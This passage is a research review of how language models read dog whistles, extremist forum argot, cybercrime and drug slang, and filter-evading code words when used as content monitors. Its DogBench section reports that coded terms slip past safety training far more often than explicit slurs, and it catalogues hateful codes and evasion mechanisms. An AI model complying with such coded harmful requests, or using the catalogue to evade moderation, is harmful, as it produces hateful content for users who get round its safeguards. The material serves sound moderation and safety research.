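Because the models did poorly at defining terms, Kruk and colleagues tried an easier task. They gave the model a term, its coded meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used it in the coded sense. For "cosmopolitan", the model would no longer have to detect that the word was suspicious or supply its antisemitic meaning, only choose whether "worldly" or "Jewish" fits each sentence better. Linguists call this word-sense disambiguation. Another example is deciding whether "bank" refers to money or a river. The model can also compare the sentences with one another.

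The test used 124 sentences and 13 terms. The models' answers varied between runs, so the team ran the task one, three or five times and kept only the answers that stayed the same. With this method, GPT-4's precision on coded sentences reached 96.2%.

Requiring the runs to agree lowered recall, because a coded sentence drops out whenever they disagree about it. Those sentences are presumably the ambiguous ones, where the speaker can most easily deny the coded meaning. Agreement also doesn't guarantee that an answer is right, since a model can make the same mistake five times. Turning down the randomness in the models' output, which makes the runs more alike, reduced precision by up to 10 points. The method worked badly for Gemini, whose answers varied more and whose safety system blocked some of them.

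The team needed high precision because they were building a dataset, and they could tolerate losing some examples. They ran GPT-4 three times on about 100,000 of their keyword matches and kept 16,550, about one in six, as the Silent Signals dataset. The real share of coded uses could be higher, since some of the discarded matches may have been coded too. But the Reddit data came from 45 forums that the team had picked for being controversial, so the share would surely be much lower in ordinary conversation.

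When the researchers checked 400 of the selected examples by hand, precision was 85.3%, well below the 96.2% in the test. Some of the apparent errors were coded uses with meanings missing from the glossary. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a dog whistle about Muslims, but some Reddit users applied the word to liberals. Counting these uses as correct raises precision to 89.4%. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, as when a congresswoman warned that the campaign against terrorism could become a war on Islam.

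A monitor could use the same method for any code in a glossary, but it would catch fewer messages than it might and would never examine a message whose code wasn't listed. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Antisemitic Incident Classification* (Halevy, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit from explicit definitions in classifying written reports of antisemitic incidents. GPT-4o missed one example incident when given only the description, but labelled it correctly once the prompt defined the categories of harm. Definitions helped most with rhetoric, such as old antisemitic tropes, while worked examples helped more with physical acts such as assault.

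A model would be more useful still if it could work out a term's meaning from examples of its use. Kruk and colleagues tested this with GPT-4, which defined 69.2% of the dog whistles fully correctly, both when given only the term and when also given three to seven examples of its coded use. If partly correct answers count, the examples raised the score from 84.6% to 92.3%, but the test apparently covered only 13 terms, so the difference is a single term. GPT-4 seems to have relied on what it already knew about the terms, which came from a published glossary.

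### More recent results

Recent work doesn't show that the problem has gone away, though much of it still uses older models. *ParsHate* (2026), a benchmark of Persian hate speech, includes a version of Llama 3 with extra training for the task. The model's F1 was 84 on explicit hate but 2 on implicit hate that relied on a cultural or historical reference. This kind made up 48% of the implicit hate in the benchmark. Not all of these references are dog whistles, but like dog whistles they require the reader to know a piece of history that isn't in the text, which the extra training had not supplied. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that general-purpose models couldn't consistently detect or decode the vocabulary of two extremist platforms.

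Nobody seems to have published dog-whistle scores for the strongest models released in 2026. These models would probably do much better than GPT-4 did on Kruk and colleagues' sentences. The best recent models beat native speakers on newly written Chinese riddles, and newer models were probably trained on the glossary, which has been online since 2023. A high score on the glossary's terms would therefore mostly show that a model had memorised them.

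### Recognising a term and refusing to use it

The newest large benchmark, DogBench, instead tests whether dog whistles get past the safety training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. For *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 11,150 prompts and compared dog whistles with explicitly toxic terms in otherwise identical requests. Across several mainstream models, the dog whistles produced harmful output about four times as often as the explicit terms.

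Some of the models may not have recognised the dog whistles. A model that takes "cosmopolitans" to mean worldly people might agree to mock them, and anybody who knows the code would call the result antisemitic. But a model could also have learned the coded meaning and comply anyway, because its safety training taught it to react mainly to explicit slurs. Either explanation would produce the fourfold difference. The second is plausible because GPT-3 often gave a hidden meaning only after the prompt hinted at a secret.

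Researchers could separate the two by asking each model, in a fresh conversation, what the term means to the group that uses it. If the models that wrote harmful text could also define the terms, the problem would be how they use their knowledge. The ratio also doesn't show how common harmful output is, since a fourfold difference could mean 4% compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%.

DogBench tests models as assistants that carry out a user's request, whereas a monitor checks other people's messages for harmful content. A model that misses the coded meaning of "cosmopolitan" while helping write a speech might catch it when asked to check the speech for antisemitism. Another model might refuse requests that sound nasty but be unable to explain to a reviewer what is wrong with them. DogBench is therefore good evidence that harmful requests can get past safety training in coded form, but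 only weak evidence of how well the same models would work as monitors.

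## How much does context help a model read a closed group's argot?

The argot of a closed group is a better test of how much context helps than Kruk and colleagues' dog whistles, because GPT-4 already knew most of those. Members coin words for use among themselves on their own forum or chat server, often faster than anyone can add them to a glossary. A monitor that doesn't know a word has to work out its meaning from context, such as the group's name, other messages that contain the word, or the surrounding conversation.

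### Two extremist forums

For *IYKYK*, de Kock and colleagues collected 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They used software to pick out 3,050 words from each forum that seemed distinctive of its members. Sociologists who specialise in the rhetoric of these groups then read ten posts containing each word and judged whether the word was in-group language.

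The experts accepted a word if seeing it somewhere neutral would make them more inclined to think that the writer belonged to the group. The accepted words therefore include more than codes, such as the names of people the group admires and words like "alpha" that mean the same thing elsewhere. They accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

De Kock and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models, meaning models trained to follow instructions, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models rising amounts of context:

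1. a definition of in-group language and the word itself
2. fuller instructions, including the forum's name and ideology
3. the same instructions and one post containing the word
4. the same instructions and ten posts

Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, was best at judging whether a word was in-group language, with F1 scores of 80.0 out of 100 for Incels and 64.4 for Stormfront. The fuller instructions raised F1 by about 10 points. Adding posts didn't reliably raise it further, because the models found more of the argot but also flagged more ordinary words.

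The two scores aren't directly comparable because in-group words made up 46% of the Incels list but only 13% of the Stormfront list. A program that flagged every word would have an F1 of 63 on Incels and 23 on Stormfront. Llama scored 17 points higher than that program on Incels and 41 points higher on Stormfront, so its lower score on Stormfront doesn't prove that it was worse at recognizing Stormfront's in-group words.

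The models did about as well when they had to pick the in-group words out of a whole post. But de Kock and colleagues checked only one word per post, so a model could wrongly flag other words in the same post without lowering its score.

Example posts helped much more with decoding. Llama 3.3 wrote definitions for 300 words per forum at each level of context, and the experts graded all 2,400 definitions. The model got 44.7% of the Incels definitions right with only the word and a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% with ten posts. For Stormfront, it got 73.5% right with ten posts, and most of the benefit came from the first post.

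The first prompt left out the forum's name, so adding it must account for some of the rise from 44.7%. But de Kock and colleagues also found that adding posts helped substantially when the prompt already named the forum. Llama was a fairly ordinary model even when they tested it, yet it could define nine in ten Incels words after reading about a postcard's worth of text (a typical Incels post has 44 characters). It had one large advantage over a working monitor, though, because the prompt had already identified the word as argot.

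### Word parts and acronyms

Incels build many of their words from a small stock of parts. To "looksmaxx" is to improve your looks, and to "healthmaxx" is to improve your health. A "tallcel" is a tall incel. *Red Flags and Cherry Picking* (2026), a study of an incel wiki, cites an earlier description of this vocabulary as a "combinatorial toolkit". Someone who has learned the parts can often interpret a newly invented word.

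The parts also make the words easy to spot. Of the 1,401 Incels words, 570 contained one of seven common parts. Leaving out those 570 words lowered the models' F1 by 13.5 points on average, and the best Incels score fell from 80.0 to 71.0.

Acronyms are harder to work out from context. Some Stormfront users end their posts with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Ten posts ending this way would show a reader that KLASP is a friendly sign-off among admirers of the Ku Klux Klan, but not what the letters stand for. Llama expanded them as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". De Kock and colleagues suspect that extra posts helped less with Stormfront's definitions because of its acronyms and symbols. Acronyms probably mattered more than symbols in this test, because the software that picked the words discarded anything not made of letters.

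Word parts don't seem to explain why Llama decoded Incels words so well. Leaving out the words with common parts made little difference to the accuracy of its definitions, and it sometimes took "-cel" to be related to excelling. De Kock and colleagues think Incels users care more about showing that they belong than about hiding what they mean. If so, their posts would tend to reveal a word's meaning whether or not it had familiar parts. That makes the 90.3% less reassuring for a monitor, because the groups that most need watching may take more care to hide what they mean.

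### When examples mislead

"Apache" refers to a transphobic joke about identifying as an attack helicopter. Llama received ten posts containing the word, all about actual helicopters, so it had no evidence of a second meaning. De Kock and colleagues also found that giving the model a single post sometimes led to a worse definition than giving it none, because the model fitted its answer too closely to that one use.

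This problem will be worst for codes made from ordinary words that members also use in the ordinary way. If one use in fifty is coded, ten randomly chosen posts that use the word will include no coded use about 82% of the time, and fifty posts will include none about 36% of the time. A monitor could look for unusual uses instead of sampling at random, but only if it already suspected that the word had a second meaning.

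Some mistakes could be serious. One Incels post mentioned "roping", which means suicide, and "going ER", which means committing a mass murder of women, after the killer Elliot Rodger. Llama translated the first as forming romantic relationships and the second as extreme distress or rage. The post was only describing a film, but a monitor that made the same mistakes with a message about the writer's own plans would miss a threat.

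In a few cases the model refused to define a term because the term was hate speech. This happened mainly with the shortest prompt, which didn't mention that the work was research into extremism. An operator could probably prevent most of these refusals by telling the monitor what it is for.

### Cybercrime chats on Discord

Discord is a chat platform divided into servers, many of them invitation-only. In *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication*, Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) used 1.28 million messages from 55 Discord servers related to cybercrime and other harmful activity. One researcher picked 100 messages that looked hard to understand. Three graduate students wrote down what they thought each message meant, first from the message alone, then with the 20 messages on either side of it, and finally with access to the channel's whole history, web search,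 dictionaries and a language model.

The researchers gave two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, either the message alone or the message with the same 40 surrounding messages. Three other students then compared every answer with a reference reading. The table shows how many of the 100 answers matched the reference.

| | Message alone | With 40 surrounding messages | With full history and outside sources |
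|---|---|---|---|
| Students (average) | 2.7 | 5.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 33 | 41 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 37 | 58 | not tested |

The surrounding messages barely helped the students, who could often tell that a conversation was about an illegal deal but not what a particular term meant. GPT-OSS-120B gained 21 matches from the same messages, probably because it had learned many of the terms in training and could use the conversation to choose between their possible meanings. The students had no list of possible meanings to choose from. In this test, context worked better as a supplement to the key than as a replacement for it.

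It's hard to say what raised the students' score to 62.7, because they got the channel history and the outside sources at the same time. Web searches and dictionaries helped with common slang and technical terms, but for 73 of the messages, Wiktionary lacked the relevant meaning of at least one term. Nobody could work out a few of the terms. For example, one user wrote "Lemme google rw", and neither the history nor the web explained what "rw" was.

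The models' errors often came from taking a coded phrase literally. In one message, an everyday phrase was code for child sexual abuse material, but the model fluently explained only its everyday meaning. Deliberate misspellings caused less trouble. The models sometimes understood "pulling m3th0d", which a keyword filter might miss, because a strange spelling still resembles the word it replaces.

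*The Evolution of Gen Alpha Slang* (Ishita and Mamidi, 2025) found the same tendency when older systems translated teenage slang into Hindi. The systems translated "GOAT", short for "greatest of all time", as the animal.

Okatsu and colleagues gave the models no hint that the chats might be criminal, to avoid pushing them towards sinister readings. An operator could give that hint. It would probably help the models with coded phrases that look innocent, but would also cause more false alarms about harmless messages.

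The messages were chosen for being difficult, so GPT-OSS-120B's 58 out of 100 does not show how well it would read ordinary traffic on these servers. The students were in Japan, and everyone wrote and judged the readings in Japanese, which may have made English slang harder for them than for an English-speaking moderator. The three judges also agreed only moderately, at 0.54 out of a possible 1.

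The reference readings are a bigger problem. The same three students agreed on them after finishing the final stage, and a security expert then reviewed them. The score of 62.7 therefore partly measures how often each student agreed with a group decision they had helped make. The students could use a language model at that stage, so its suggestions may also have ended up in the references, which could favour the models under test. The students' confidence was also a poor guide to whether a reading matched the reference, averaging 78.5 out of 100 for readings that did and 75.8 for readings that didn't.

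A monitor with access to a server could read months of its history, so the most useful missing result is how GPT-OSS would have done with the whole channel. It might have done much better, but the extra history would also add more irrelevant text. Several conversations often run through a Discord channel at once, and the message that explains a term may be thousands of lines away from the one that uses it.

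### Teenagers, queer slang and drug talk

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) compared 24 users aged 11 to 14 with parents, professional moderators and four models on 100 expressions used by children born since 2010. Mehta was in middle school at the time, and Giunchiglia is a computer scientist. The figures shown here are percentages and include two of the four models.

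| | Basic meaning | How meaning varies with context | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11–14 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| Moderators | 72 | 45 | 38 |
| Parents | 68 | 42 | 35 |
| Claude | 68.1 | 56.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.2 | 52.3 | 38.4 |

The models did about as well as the adults whose job is to protect these children, and far worse than the children. The children's lead is somewhat inflated, because young users had validated the answers counted as correct. The models are also old by now.

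"Let him cook" shows why the last two columns are so much lower for everyone but the children. Players say it to praise someone who is doing well or to mock someone who is about to fail. You can usually tell which from the rest of the chat. But the prompts gave the models only the expression and asked how its meaning might vary, so the scores don't measure how well a model would do if it could read the chat.

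In the newer paper *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) asked models to define queer slang with and without an example sentence. Given only the term, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 70% of the time and Llama 4 Scout 64%. With an example sentence and a prompt that called the term queer slang, they reached 100% and 90%, and the rest of Llama's answers were partly right. Neither model could define "lesbotorium" from the term alone, but both worked it out from the sentence. Without a sentence, they tended to give words like "bear" their everyday meaning.

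Each of these percentages comes from 50 definitions that the researchers marked by hand. The sentences came from Urban Dictionary, whose contributors write examples to illustrate a word, so they probably make its meaning clearer than ordinary messages do. Claude had also apparently seen many of the sentences before. In a check for memorised text, Denitto and Savoldi estimated that it recognised 57% to 62% of them.

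Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, came close to removing the key altogether. They took 80 tweets that used slang for opioids and 80 that used the same words in other senses, such as "smack" for a blow, and replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon, a video game creature. A model could no longer recall the word's meaning, so it had to judge from the rest of the tweet whether it was about opioids.

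When Pokémon names replaced the slang in the tweets, GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 98.1% precision and 58.7% recall. With the original words, every model had an F1 of at least 0.889. The fall in recall is a rough measure of how much of the signal was in the slang itself. It may be a slight overestimate, since a Pokémon's name could make a model think the tweet was about a game. The models also only had to identify the topic, which is easier than identifying which drug the word stood for.

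*RAGing Against Misogyny* (2026) describes a system that automatically looks up slang in a glossary and adds the definitions to the prompt. In one comment, a model without the definition took "roasties", an incel insult for women, to be something that women wear. When given the definition, it understood the comment as an attack on women who use make-up. In another example, the system found the right entry, but the model's explanation still left out part of what the writer was implying about women.

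Detecting slang is difficult even with a glossary. In *From Utterances to Networks* (2026), researchers gave models a Reddit comment, the comments it was replying to, and glossary entries for its possible slang. The models still had difficulty judging which words carried their slang meaning, particularly when they had to check a list of terms at once.

### Training on the group's own text

Another way to supply context is to train a model on the group's posts. De Kock and colleagues further trained XLM-T, a small model that classifies text, on about 9 million posts from each forum. They then trained it to rate posts from another dataset, mostly jihadist and far-right, for how radical they were and how urgently somebody should intervene.

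On English posts, training on posts from the Incels and Stormfront forums raised the radicalism score (F1 averaged over the categories) from 56.4 to 60.0. Training on Incels posts raised the urgency score from 64.6 to 68.1, while training on Stormfront posts alone lowered it slightly. Combining forum training with a related task, such as predicting the writer's ideology, gave the best results, up to 69.0 for urgency and 62.1 for radicalism. On French posts, the training helped little, and radicalism scores mostly fell.

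It is a little surprising that posts by incels helped the model rate jihadist and far-right material. The model may have learned something about hostile online writing in general. But the gains are modest and are in rating whole posts, so they don't show that the model learned what any particular word meant.

### Does filtering toxic text weaken monitors?

Developers often remove toxic text from the training data for general-purpose models. De Kock and colleagues point out that this could leave a model with little experience of the language a monitor has to read.

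*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured the trade-off by training models on versions of the same web text, filtered to different degrees using Perspective API toxicity scores. The models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxic text, even after further training on that task. Models trained on data with the least toxic documents removed were the best at identifying toxic text. Heavy filtering also lowered the models' scores on unrelated questions, possibly because they had less text to learn from.

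Filtering training data can also harm people unintentionally. The survey *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023) reports earlier findings that filtering removes minority dialects and mentions of minority identities. A monitor trained on little of a minority group's language may then mistake its harmless slang for hostility.

The argument for filtering is that most models are used mainly to write for the public. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) reports that models trained on filtered text produced output with lower peak toxicity. Developers can also make up for some of the lost knowledge later by supplying definitions, example posts or further training. A model that needs ten posts to understand a word may be good enough if the operator can always supply that many.

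Some evidence suggests that developers can train a model on toxic text and still make its output less toxic. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), researchers added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to clean training data. Without further intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxic output after training, those that had seen more 4chan text ended up less toxic than the others, up to a point. Their explanation is that a model with a clearer internal representation of toxicity is easier to steer away from it.

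None of this directly measures how much filtering hurts a model's ability to monitor argot. Longpre and colleagues used models with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and tested them on toxic language in general. Filtering probably does the most damage to a model's knowledge of words that no outsider has written about. A filter may keep a polite article explaining a dog whistle but would remove the angry forum posts from which a model could learn an unlisted word. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their data includes a group's forum, then asking both to define the group's words, first without any posts as context and then with ten. If ten posts closed the gap between the models, filtering would matter much less for monitors that have access to a group's messages.

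De Kock and colleagues suggest using separate models for writing text and for monitoring it. That would avoid the conflict, since a monitor that only flags messages for trained reviewers can safely learn a lot of offensive language. But platforms would have to build and update a specialised model, and many would rather use a general-purpose one that someone else has already filtered.

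## Can a model notice a code that nobody has catalogued?

Software and sociologists picked out the Incels words that Llama 3.3 then defined from ten posts. A monitor that watches a group as it talks also has to notice words that nobody has picked out, and there will always be some because groups replace their codes.

### Why lists go out of date

Users tend to drop a code word once outsiders recognise it. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes this in content that promotes eating disorders. When platforms ban terms such as "thinspo", users start writing "th!nsp0" instead. Some users also post pictures of deer and fawns, which stand for frailty. If the picture appears with "accountability", a word that a platform could hardly ban, members know to post their height and weight in the comments.

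Replacement can even happen within one conversation. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) gives examples from Roblox, a gaming platform whose filter turns banned words into hash signs. In one, the filter blocked a player's insult, and the player then typed a single letter in its place. Anyone who had seen the blocked message could guess what the letter meant, but a filter that checks each message separately can't use that earlier message.

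Members also have to understand the new code, which limits how obscure it can be. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with seven language models and 700 examples of disguised wording about COVID-19. Heavier disguises were harder to detect but also harder to understand. Since models stood in for human readers, this trade-off might differ for a group whose members know each other well.

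A code may also reach one community long before another. *Who leads?* (Boholm, Rettenegger and colleagues, 2025) examines dog whistles on two Swedish forums. Changes on the more radical forum, Flashback, helped predict later changes on Familjeliv, but not the other way around. Watching a radical forum might therefore give some warning of changes on a mainstream one.

Even a new list has gaps. Carpenter and colleagues tested six published lists of opioid terms on 4,062 tweets, and the lists caught between 5% and 39% of the tweets about opioids. Two of the lists lacked the word "fentanyl". Language models working without a list caught 69% to 97%. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because the researchers labelled every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related or uncertain, but only a sample of the rest.

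Without a list of codes, outsiders can compare how people use a word inside and outside the group, track who adopts it and when, or ask a model to look for known ways of encoding meaning.

### Comparing a word's use inside and outside a group

Someone who asks for a "rat" on a hacking forum probably wants a remote access trojan, a program for controlling another person's computer. The words around "rat" on that forum resemble the words around "malware" elsewhere more than those around "mouse". Seyler, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this kind of similarity to match jargon with plain words well before today's models, in *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums*.

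They had 376,989 posts from four underground forums, including the drug market Silk Road, and 1.2 million Reddit threads as a sample of ordinary language. The method has four steps:

1. Take the 10,000 most frequent words in the two collections combined.
2. For each word, count which other words appear within ten places of it, separately for the forums and for Reddit.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
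4. Compare each forum word with all the Reddit words, and choose the one with the most similar surroundings.

The comparison uses a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Here P(x) is the share of the forum word's neighbours that are the word x, and Q(x) is the same share for the Reddit word. D is zero if the two words have identical surroundings and grows as their surroundings become more different. A forum word that matches itself on Reddit probably has its ordinary meaning. If "rat" matches "malware" instead, it may be jargon, and "malware" is a rough translation.

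Seyler and colleagues had no answer key for real jargon, so they first tested the method on artificial jargon. They split the Reddit text randomly in two and disguised 500 words in one half by adding a mark to them. The method had to match each disguised word to its original in the other half, for example the marked "strawberry" to "strawberry". It scored 0.892, where ranking the right answer first counts as 1, second as 0.5, third as 0.33 and so on. A rival method scored 0.479.

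This was an easy version of the problem because both halves came from the same Reddit communities and the disguised word never appeared in any other sense. For real jargon, Seyler and colleagues report 11 hand-checked examples but no overall accuracy. "Pineapple" and "blueberry" both matched "kush", a type of cannabis, and "shrooms" matched "lsd", a different drug. The method seems to find the right topic more reliably than the exact meaning, though a monitor may only need to know that "pineapple" refers to a drug.

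The method is weakest on the codes that are already hardest to notice. If members mostly use "pineapple" for the fruit, the word will probably match itself, and the method will miss its coded use. It will also miss a word that a few members adopted last week, because that word won't be among the 10,000 most frequent.

### Tracking who adopts a word, and when

A small faction may use a word heavily while most of the community ignores it, or the whole community may drop it after a month. Averaging over everyone and the whole period can hide both patterns, so de Kock (2024) tracked users and months as well as words in *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context*.

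The data came from 50 Reddit forums in the "manosphere", a loose collection of anti-women communities that includes incels. There were over 4 million posts from April to December 2018, by 33,880 users. The best version of the method works like this:

1. For each month, calculate how much more often each user writes each word than Reddit users in general do. If a word makes up one in 1,000 of a user's words and one in 100,000 of Reddit's, the ratio is 100. The method takes the logarithm and sets negative values to zero.
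2. Compress this table into a short list of numbers for each user and each word, so that users with similar vocabularies get similar numbers. The training discourages large changes from one month to the next.
3. Sort the users into five clusters and average the numbers in each.
4. Score each word by how strongly it goes with each cluster in each month, and keep the highest score.

De Kock tested the resulting ranking on 1,803 words, 944 of them in-group terms. The measure was average precision, which is high when the in-group terms come near the top. The method scored 0.77, compared with 0.68 for the best method based on word frequencies and 0.52 for a random order. Treating the whole manosphere as one cluster lowered the score to 0.63, so allowing for factions helps.

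Adding other social information, in this case which users posted in the same threads, left the score at 0.76. De Kock did not test the method without its monthly windows, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed. Splitting a simple frequency method by month made it slightly worse.

More seriously, the test left out most of the words that matter here. De Kock concentrated on new word forms such as "foid", an incel insult for a woman, because annotators can judge them more reliably. A standard word could enter the test only if an earlier manosphere list already included it. The method can score ordinary words too, but it gives each word a single score, whichever meaning a user intends. The 0.77 is therefore little evidence of whether the method could find a new code like "cosmopolitan". The method also ignored words with 20 or fewer users, so it would miss a code used only by a small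 cell.

*From Utterances to Networks* followed the spread of 3,965 slang terms across 54 Reddit forums. A term gained more new users when the people already using it linked otherwise separate parts of the forum, and fewer when they were only well connected locally. A monitor could use this to decide which candidate words to check first. But the study started from glossaries written by the forums' moderators, so it shows how catalogued words spread and doesn't discover new ones.

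### Searching near known dog whistles

The methods described so far need a collection of text from a particular group. On a large open platform, a monitor may instead start with a few known codes and look for others in similar posts. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tests this task. Each system was given 20% of the known dog whistles found in a collection of posts and had to find the other 80%. Most of the terms came from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary.

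Sasse and colleagues' system, EarShot, turns every post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each post that contains a known dog whistle, it finds the other post closest in meaning. One version then asks a language model to list any dog whistles in those posts. The other discards posts that a classifier labels harmless and extracts keywords from the rest. Sasse and colleagues compared both versions with older methods, including Word2Vec, which looks for words that appear in similar contexts.

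The table gives precision and recall as percentages for the best version of each system. Sasse and colleagues chose the best version using a score that favours precision, to reduce the work for human reviewers.

| | Reddit | Gab | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 5.5 / 8.4 | 1.6 / 4.1 | 3.0 / 1.5 |
| EarShot with keywords | 14.9 / 13.5 | 14.8 / 1.7 | 10.0 / 1.5 |
| EarShot with a language model | 20.3 / 56.3 | 3.0 / 13.6 | 0.9 / 60.3 |

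The Reddit posts were the easiest because they came from Kruk and colleagues' Silent Signals dataset, so nearly all contained a dog whistle. The 300,000 posts from Gab, a far-right social network, were unfiltered. On Twitter, the language model found 60% of the missing terms, but a reviewer would have had to read more than 100 suggestions for each one. Even this sample had a higher proportion of dog whistles than Twitter itself, because the researchers arranged for one tweet in seven to contain a term from the glossary.

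The precision figures penalize a system for finding a real dog whistle that isn't on the list, even though discovering such terms is the goal. Sasse and colleagues therefore also read the output of their best systems. On Reddit they found "zogbots", which builds on the listed term "ZOG", an abbreviation for an antisemitic conspiracy theory. On Gab they found "Wakanda", the fictional African country in Marvel's films, which users applied to Black people. They also count "oligarchy" and "brainwashing" as discoveries, which seems more doubtful because people often use both words literally in angry political posts. On Twitter they found nothing new, because the best-scoring system there made so few suggestions.

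The systems often missed recent terms, such as "jogger", which became a racist code in 2020 after white men killed Ahmaud Arbery while he was jogging. They also missed emojis and phrases with common innocent uses, such as "Federal Reserve". The classifier in the keyword version probably made this worse by removing posts that don't sound hateful. The language models had at most 13 billion parameters and are now old, so a current model would surely produce a better list. But that might be partly because it had memorized the glossary, a risk Sasse and colleagues acknowledge even for the models they used.

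### Looking for known ways of encoding meaning

People invent new code words all the time, but they make many of them in familiar ways. A monitor that knows those ways might recognise a new code without having seen the word before. Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, drew up a taxonomy of such mechanisms, with 11 classes and 33 subtypes:

| Class | Example | Meaning |
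|---|---|---|
| Changed spelling | w33d | weed |
| Similar sound | not see | Nazi |
| Shortening | DV | domestic violence |
| Cipher or other fixed rule | 1312 | ACAB, from positions in the alphabet |
| New meaning for an existing sign | accountant | sex worker |
| Word-building | covidiot | COVID + idiot |
| Alias for a person or organisation | the bald billionaire | Jeff Bezos |
| Indirect description | spicy content | pornography |
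| Metaphor or association | snow | cocaine |
| Pictures and symbols | juice emoji | Jews |
| Another language or script | muerte | death |

One study tested whether putting a taxonomy in a model's prompt would help it detect codes. The test set had 1,400 TikTok captions from March to May 2026 and 600 Bluesky posts from the preceding autumn and winter. Two annotators marked the coded expressions, and 44.8% of the posts contained at least one. Every prompt included the same four worked examples, and some also included the taxonomy.

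Each cell in the table gives the result without the taxonomy, then with it. The first row averages the F1 for coded posts and the F1 for innocent ones. The last two rows are for identifying the coded words themselves, where a model got credit if the words it marked overlapped enough with the ones annotators chose.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for whole posts | 0.771 → 0.839 | 0.816 → 0.830 | 0.790 → 0.822 |
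| Coded posts caught | 60.3% → 77.2% | 71.9% → 80.2% | 66.9% → 73.4% |
| Innocent posts flagged | 6.7% → 10.0% | 9.4% → 14.4% | 9.7% → 9.7% |
| Recall of coded words | 0.483 → 0.623 | 0.618 → 0.660 | 0.534 → 0.589 |
| Precision on coded words | 0.791 → 0.707 | 0.746 → 0.720 | 0.683 → 0.713 |

All three models caught more coded posts with the taxonomy. Much of Sonnet 4.6's change came from flagging more posts in general, so its F1 hardly rose. DeepSeek V4 caught more coded posts without flagging more innocent ones, which is a clearer improvement. GPT-5.4 gained the most, but it also started lowest.

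The researchers also tried four earlier taxonomies, and two of them left GPT-5.4 with a lower F1 than it had with no taxonomy. They attribute this to gaps in those taxonomies' coverage. The prompt probably made the gaps matter more, because it limited the model to codes that fit the listed categories. A monitor given the new taxonomy and the same restriction could likewise ignore a code that fits none of its eleven categories. Adding an "other" category would be easy to try.

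But covering more mechanisms can't fully explain the gains. When Firoozfar and colleagues removed one class at a time from the prompt, GPT-5.4's accuracy always fell. Removing the class for other languages and scripts cut accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, or about 48 posts, but only ten posts contained such a code, so most of the additional errors must have involved something else. GPT-5.4 seems sensitive to changes in the prompt that have little to do with the class in question, and some of the smaller differences between taxonomies may have the same cause.

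The taxonomy does seem useful for codes that combine mechanisms. For example, "161" stands for AFA, the initials of Anti-Fascist Action, with each digit giving a letter's position in the alphabet. The test set had 257 such combinations, and GPT-5.4 found 147 of them with the taxonomy and 101 without it.

A second test used 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps that other researchers had collected and labelled, about half of them coded. Firoozfar and colleagues didn't adapt the taxonomy to Chinese, yet it helped more than it had in English. F1 rose from 0.496 to 0.672 for GPT-5.4, from 0.708 to 0.807 for Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.443 to 0.567 for DeepSeek V4. This is good evidence that the taxonomy is useful beyond its creators' own data. But GPT-5.4 still caught only 42% of the coded reviews and DeepSeek V4 only 26%. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked for codes with sensitive or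 restricted meanings, and a complaint about a restaurant isn't obviously either.

### Were the codes new to the models?

To get enough coded posts, Firoozfar and colleagues supplemented random sampling with posts that contained a seed term, or a phrase close to one, from a list based on earlier studies and a pilot search. Annotators then judged whether each post was coded, so a seed term did not guarantee a positive label. But the sampling favours codes that researchers had already catalogued, and the models' training data probably included discussions of many of them.

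This matters most for codes like "accountant". A reader can work out "w33d" from its appearance, but nothing in the word "accountant" suggests sex work. With the taxonomy, GPT-5.4 caught 71% of the posts that gave an existing sign a new meaning, up from 56% without it. It may have inferred the meanings from context, or the taxonomy may have prompted it to recall meanings it already knew, much as the word "secretly" did for GPT-3. The overall scores don't show which explanation is right.

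Firoozfar and colleagues trained simple classifiers as a comparison, placing all posts found through the same keyword in either the training set or the test set. The classifiers were therefore tested on keywords they had not been trained on, and they classified about 68% of posts correctly. Nobody outside the AI companies can separate the data this way for GPT-5.4, whose training data already includes much of the web. Separate scores for the randomly sampled posts would help a little, though those posts also contain plenty of old codes.

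Using posts from after a model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, doesn't solve the problem either. A TikTok caption from May 2026 can contain "420", which has meant cannabis for decades, so the code itself has to be new. A better test would record when each code first appeared, as Kim and colleagues did for Korean words, and compare codes from before and after the cutoff that use the same mechanism and are about equally hard for people to decode. The models would also have to work without web search.

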